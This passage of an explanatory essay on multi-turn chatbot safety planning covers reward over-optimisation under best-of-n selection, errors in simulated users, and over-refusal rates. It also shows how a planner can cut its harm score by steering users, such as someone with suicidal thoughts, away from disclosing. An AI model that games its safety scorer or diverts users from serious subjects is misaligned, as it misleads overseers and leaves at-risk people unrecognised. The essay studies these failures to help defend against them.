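With *w* at 0.5, a conversation with three turns scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.4, although its average is 0.7. A conversation with four turns scored 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. This is a softer form of the worst-turn rule described earlier. It improves on applying that rule to harm alone because each turn's score includes usefulness, so a pointless refusal can also be the worst turn.

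The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed the safety and helpfulness tests in multi-turn conversations, with GPT-5-nano as the judge:

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.66% | 46.48% |
| TIS, an earlier method using single-turn data | 36.68% | 33.16% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 50.31% | 66.86% |
| SaFeR-Steer | 64.89% | 72.35% |

TIS raised safety by 12 points but lowered helpfulness by 13, the expected trade-off. SaFeR-Steer raised both sharply. Most of that gain came from the example conversations, which Hu and colleagues had filtered for both. In tests on the smaller 3B model, removing the combined worst-and-average reward lowered safety and helpfulness by about 4 points each.

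The higher helpfulness partly reflects better refusals. The test conversations start harmlessly and introduce risks later, and SaFeR-Steer learned to decline while offering a safe alternative, which the judge could count as helpful. Such refusals are better for the user, but the higher helpfulness doesn't show that people with harmless questions get more answers.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, tested their model on harmless questions directly. Their stated goal is to maximize helpfulness over a conversation while keeping the average safety score at or above a minimum, but they train on a weighted sum in which helpfulness counts only a tenth as much as safety. Even so, their version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B refused fewer harmless prompts than the original model. On PHTest, it refused 12.76%, compared with 17.00% for the original and 27.01% for a version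 trained on SPA-VL, an earlier safety dataset. On OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, the rates were 7.5%, 8.5% and 17.5%, in the same order.

Zhu and colleagues' result can't be credited to the weighted sum alone, because they first fine-tuned the model on about 500 examples. These included refusals that give reasons and, by their account, ordinary health and finance questions with real answers. Training on those answers may have done as much to prevent over-refusal as the small weight on helpfulness.

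## How can planning against the score go wrong?

Planning against a harm score can go wrong in three ways. The guard model may rate a harmful conversation as safe, or the simulated user may behave unlike the real one. Even if both are accurate, the planner may improve the score by changing what the user says without making anyone safer.

### When the search finds the scorer's mistakes

Every guard model makes some mistakes, and a selector that looks for the highest score is unusually likely to find them. Suppose a chatbot answers a risky request with three kinds of draft. 70% are safe and get a safety score of 0.90. Another 29% are harmful and get 0.20. The last 1% are harmful too, but the guard model misreads their wording and gives them 0.99. All these numbers are invented. The selector shows the draft with the highest score:

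| Number of drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Chance that the chosen draft is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 63% |

With five drafts, at least one is nearly always safe, and the pool rarely includes a harmful draft that the scorer misreads as safe. A pool of 100 probably includes one, and the search always picks it. A developer who watched only the average score would see it steadily improve while the replies became more dangerous. This is called over-optimisation, where the measured score improves while the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

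*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item the most, and so pays too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring draft is more likely than the others to have been scored too high.

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, let the smaller models choose among many replies, and checked the choices with the large one. As the number of replies grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the true score *R*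 followed a simple curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the chatbot away from its original behavior. α sets the initial benefit of selecting, and β sets how quickly the scorer's mistakes reduce that benefit. If α were 1 and β 0.25, the true score would be 0.70 with five replies, peak at 1.00 with about 150, and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using tests with up to 1,000 replies, then used it to predict a test with up to 60,000.

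Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, regardless of size. A larger chatbot gained less from the selection, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its original behavior as a smaller one's did.

The true score must fall because of errors that aren't ordinary random ones, such as very large errors or errors that are most common among the highest-scoring replies. The misread drafts in the first table are an example. If the errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to true quality, choosing by the score would help less than the scores suggest, but it would never do harm.

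*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers. A reward model chose among answers that Llama-3.2-3B had written to grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

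Wachi and colleagues' experiment with adversarial prompts is closer to a safety planner's task. In that experiment, a larger pool of drafts led to harmful choices more often with one reward model but less often with another. Over-optimisation is therefore a risk for safety selectors, but how soon it starts depends heavily on the scorer.

### How hard does SCOPE search?

SCOPE chooses among only five drafts at a time, but it does so at every turn, and the effects add up over a conversation. Each choice among five independent drafts adds at most log 5 − 4/5, or about 0.81, to the square of *d*. After five turns the total is at most about 4, the same limit as for a single choice among about 150 finished conversations.

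The real total is probably smaller, because SCOPE's drafts resemble one another and its estimates are noisy. Gao and colleagues also warn that this measure is poor for comparing different methods. Still, a selector that seems to change little at each turn can change a whole conversation considerably.

SCOPE values a reply by the average of its rollouts, not by the best one, which helps limit over-optimisation. Suppose four simulated futures are worth −0.2 each, and the guard model wrongly gives a fifth a value of 1.0. The maximum is 1.0, but the average is only 0.04, so the mistake has much less influence. In their practical guide, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the maximum in searches for computer code, where running the program shows reliably whether it works, and using averages or sums for math. A guard model's score for a conversation is much less reliable than a test of a program,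 so averaging seems the right choice for SCOPE.

### How can developers limit the damage?

The most direct remedy is to stop searching before the true quality falls. A developer needs a separate grader to find that point. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to plan and to grade, so they could not have detected a fall.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality has at most one turning point as the selection gets stronger. Their program HedgeTune uses this to calculate how many drafts the selector should compare. A developer first has both the ordinary scorer and a more trustworthy judge score a sample of replies. The judge can be slow and expensive because the developer needs it only once. For SCOPE, people could grade conversations that the system planned with one, two and three seconds per turn, and the developer could keep the setting with the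 best grades. The grader has to stay out of the selection, though. If a developer keeps adjusting the system until the results pass a second guard model, the system is being optimized against that model too.

Another option is soft selection, which chooses among the drafts at random but favors those with high scores:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Soft selection picks a draft at random but favors higher scores, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose the scorer misreads one draft and gives it 0.99, while two safe drafts get 0.90. Best-of-N always picks the misread draft, while soft selection with λ at 10 picks it 55% of the time. In one test by Khalaf and colleagues, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 replies. With around 50 drafts or more, soft selection with a well-chosen λ improved the true score by about 10% over best-of-N.

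This method sometimes picks a draft that the guard model has correctly recognized as harmful. With λ at 10, a harmful draft that scores 0.20 is almost never chosen over one that scores 0.99. With λ at 2, it is about a fifth as likely to be chosen as the 0.99 draft, which few developers would accept.

Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual replies, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical replies. The network's predictions are less accurate for unusual replies, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's score. With 512 answers per math problem, accuracy was 81.1%, close to the method's peak of 82.6%. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most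 typical answer worked better there, at 22.1%.

This remedy could backfire in a safety selector. If a jailbreak makes the chatbot comply 90% of the time, refusals are the unusual drafts, so the method would lower their scores. To avoid this, the network would have to learn from good replies to harmful requests rather than from the chatbot's usual replies.

Developers can also score each draft with an ensemble of guard models and use the worst score. If two guard models each score 1% of drafts wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only one draft in 10,000. But guard models trained on similar data will share some mistakes. If they share half, both are wrong on about 0.5% of drafts. In the example with 100 drafts, this lowers the chance of a harmful choice from 63% to about 39%, which is still too high.

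More data would make the scorer itself better, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much selection can improve true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data, and *K* is the strength of the selection (the square of *d* in the earlier formula). σ is the spread of true quality among the replies, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise the limit further. With *p* at its maximum of 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

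Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human. The best true score they could reach grew with the square root of log *M*, as the theory predicts. Guard models usually learn from texts labeled safe or unsafe rather than from comparisons, but they too probably gain less from each additional label.

### When the simulated user is wrong

Even a perfect guard model is of little use if it scores a conversation that would never happen. This is SCOPE's weakest point, because its transition model predicted users' messages less well than the chatbot's replies. The transition model also learned mostly from conversations with Vicuna, and people may answer a newer chatbot differently. For example, an older model that often misunderstands its users may get more complaints and corrections.

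Guo and colleagues point out that a safety-trained model simulating a malicious user may drop the role or refuse to pursue the harmful goal. They therefore trained a smaller model to stay in the role, used it only while training their monitor, TrajSafe, and tested the monitor with a different simulator. This is good practice, but the simulated users in the test followed written plans towards fixed goals. Planning should matter most for undecided users, who are easier to influence.

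Prediction errors also grow from turn to turn, because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose that every turn adds an error of 0.10 to the predicted harm score and makes the existing error 30% larger. The last row gives the weight of each turn in SCOPE's reward, as calculated earlier:

| Predicted turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the harm score | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
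| Weight in SCOPE's reward | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

The fifth prediction is nine times as far off as the first, but SCOPE's reward gives the fifth almost two thirds of the weight. The total is off by about 0.70. SCOPE plans again after every real message, so it doesn't rely on old forecasts, but each new forecast has the same problem.

A shorter horizon would reduce the error but miss harm that develops late. Chen and colleagues found that searching deeper helped up to about four turns, so the benefit apparently outweighed the growing error in their tests, at least as measured by Llama Guard 2.

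### Does only the ranking have to be right?

Chen and colleagues argue that only the ranking of the replies matters, which answers some of these doubts well. Their argument holds for any error that affects all candidates equally. The error of 0.70 above does no damage if every candidate's forecast is too high by 0.70. Similarly, if a polite simulator halves every chance of harm in the vaping example, the 5% and 30% become 2.5% and 15%, and the planner still picks reply A.

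The argument fails when the errors differ between candidates. Suppose one reply is actually better than another by 0.19, and the two forecasts have independent errors that follow a bell curve. With a typical error of 0.1, the planner picks the worse reply 9% of the time. That rises to 33% with a typical error of 0.3 and to 44% with 0.9, which is only slightly better than choosing at random.

The style of a reply can easily cause errors of this kind. If simulated users nearly always give a harmless answer to a friendly question, the planner will favor replies that end with a friendly question, even for people who would ignore it. Planning for the worst of several user models, as Picano and Niyato do, helps if at least one of the models correctly predicts how those people would respond.

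Comparing more candidates adds to the problem, because the planner picks the one with the most favorable forecast, and favorable forecasts are often mistaken. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated robot arm that had to complete tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without hitting obstacles or human hands. At each step, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and a score combined predicted safety and progress.

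This is look-ahead with a safety score, and the researchers could make the simulator wrong on purpose. They either added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Over all 60 test cases, the results were:

| Method | Runs with a safety violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed movement, no selection | 10.3% | 43.8% |
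| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 4.5% | 49.8% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 9.1% | 47.0% |

Looking ahead with a faulty simulator reduced violations on average, but only by about a fifth as much as with a simulator without those faults. In some tasks, more searching made the robot less safe. In one group of tasks near human hands, violations rose from 10% to 18% when the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it shows the effect clearly, so it isn't typical.

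In a further test, the selector accepted only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. When the predicted positions contained errors, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions would not have caught any of these unsafe movements, because the simulator had predicted no violation.

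Soft selection cut violations modestly, from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong. Reweighting safety and progress in the score solved the problem in tasks near human hands, where violations fell to 4%, but worsened results across the other cases with the weak simulated arm.

A chat planner that compares five drafts will encounter fewer mistaken forecasts than a robot that compares 75 movements. But nobody knows exactly how a simulated chat user differs from a real one, whereas the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with their physics simulator.

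Only tests with people can show whether a planner's choices make real conversations less harmful. SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark, compares chatbot ratings based on simulated conversations with ratings from real users. A simulator could do well on this benchmark and still be too inaccurate for planning, because it mainly has to rank the chatbots correctly. A planner needs to predict how one person's next message will depend on which of five similar replies that person sees. A direct test would show each reply to a different group of people at the same point in a conversation, then check whether the planner's choice led to the least harmful conversations.

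### Improving the score by changing the user's words

If the user's words count towards the harm score, the planner can improve the score by getting the user to write something else. This would be a problem even with a perfect guard model and a perfect simulator.

Suppose that 100 people tell a chatbot they have been feeling low, and 20 of them are thinking about suicide. Reply X asks whether they have had thoughts of harming themselves, and 16 of the 20 say yes. Reply Y suggests a film to take their mind off things, and only 2 of the 20 bring up their thoughts. Assume that the guard model gives a conversation a harm score of 0.60 if the user mentions suicidal thoughts and 0.02 otherwise. The numbers are again invented:

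| | Reply X: asks directly | Reply Y: suggests a film |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk who say so | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| People at risk whom the chatbot doesn't recognize | 4 | 18 |
| Expected harm score | 0.113 | 0.032 |

The planner picks Y by a wide margin. The simulator predicted every answer correctly, and the guard model correctly flagged some of the conversations as being about something serious. The mistake is in the reward, which counts the user's words as the harm itself when they are only a sign of it.

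Making the user's messages milder can be a good thing. If someone is furious with a neighbor and writes threats, a calm reply may help them settle down, and their next messages will be less violent because they are less angry. This kind of de-escalation is one of the best reasons to plan ahead. The film suggestion, however, changes only the person's writing and leaves their thoughts the same.

A harm score doesn't distinguish between a user who has dealt with a subject and one who has only dropped it, because the text becomes milder in both cases. The conversation sometimes contains a clue, such as whether a user who was angry at a neighbor decides to talk to them tomorrow or just starts chatting about films. But a guard model built to detect unsafe content isn't designed to detect this difference. Developers should assume that users may need to raise subjects such as self-harm.

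TrajSafe's monitor can instruct the chatbot to ask what the user intends, which brings more information into the conversation, or to divert the user towards another goal. Its reward does not distinguish between the two instructions, so if diverting users makes their later messages milder, the monitor can learn to choose diversion even when a question would have given the chatbot more information.

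Picano and Niyato avoid part of this problem because they treat users' words only as evidence of dependence, not as the harm itself. In their model, a reply can affect what users disclose only by changing how dependent they are, so the planner gains nothing by keeping them quiet.

A real chatbot can break this assumption by changing the subject. The user then stops disclosing painful things but remains just as dependent, so the planner's estimate of the risk falls without good reason. The planner also doesn't particularly favor asking questions, because it compares fixed sequences of strategies and so ignores how the chatbot could use an answer that revealed the user's true stage.

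### Can a different reward remove the incentive?

The simplest change is to score only the assistant's text, which Chen and colleagues did not test. In the example above, this removes most, but not all, of the incentive to avoid the subject. Once someone has mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot has to answer, and a guard model may rate even a very good answer as slightly more harmful than small talk. If a good answer gets a harm score of 0.10 and small talk gets 0.02, the expected harm is 0.033 for the direct question and 0.022 for the film suggestion. The gap shrinks from 0.081 to 0.011, but the planner still suggests the film.

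The incentive would disappear completely only if the guard model scored a good answer about suicide no worse than small talk, and the question itself no worse than the film suggestion. A developer could instead add a reward for supporting people who disclose something serious, but if that reward were too large, the chatbot would start pressing people to talk about distress.

Researchers had already studied this kind of problem in recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products people see next. A recommender that maximizes clicks over several months can get more of them by shifting people's tastes toward ones that lead to more clicks. Picano and Niyato mention earlier work that estimates the preference shifts a recommender causes and penalizes them. In chat, a planner could predict the user's messages after each candidate reply and after a neutral one, then penalize the difference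 between the two predictions. But calming an angry person also changes what they write, so the penalty would discourage de-escalation as well as avoidance.

They also mention path-specific objectives, which control unwanted incentives by counting only some of the ways in which an action affects the reward. Looking one turn ahead, an ordinary planner gives reply *a* the value

$$\sum_u P(u \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,u)$$

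where *u* is the user's answer, *s* is the conversation so far, and *R* is the reward for the turn. One path-specific version would be

$$\sum_u P(u \mid s,a_0)\,R(s,a,u)$$

where *a*₀ is a fixed neutral reply. The probabilities now describe how the user would have answered the neutral reply, so they are the same for every candidate, and the planner can't gain by changing the answer. The question about suicide and the film suggestion would then differ only in the score of their own wording.

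Unfortunately, the two replies about vaping would also tie. One was better only because it made the user less likely to turn to drugs, an effect the new formula ignores. Giving no credit for influencing the user removes the incentive to manipulate, but also much of the benefit of looking ahead.

MONA, a training method from 2025, keeps the foresight but takes it out of the system's own search for reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximizes only its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. A chatbot could choose replies by a similar rule:

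$$a^* = \arg\max_a \bigl(r(s,a) + A(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the score of the reply itself, and *A* is the overseer's approval. An overseer who knows how to support people in distress could approve of the direct question, even though it leads to conversations that the guard model rates as more harmful. This works only if the overseer judges whether the reply is good for the user. If *A* were only a forecast of later guard-model scores, the rule would be the same as ordinary planning, and the model would still have an incentive to keep the user quiet.

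Under this approach, the chatbot can't benefit from a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. People are also too slow to approve every reply, so another model would have to learn to predict their approval. A selector that compared many drafts could then over-optimise that model's score.

None of these changes to the reward protects against deliberate misuse, because anyone who can run the search can also reverse the reward and look for the replies that lead to the most harm.
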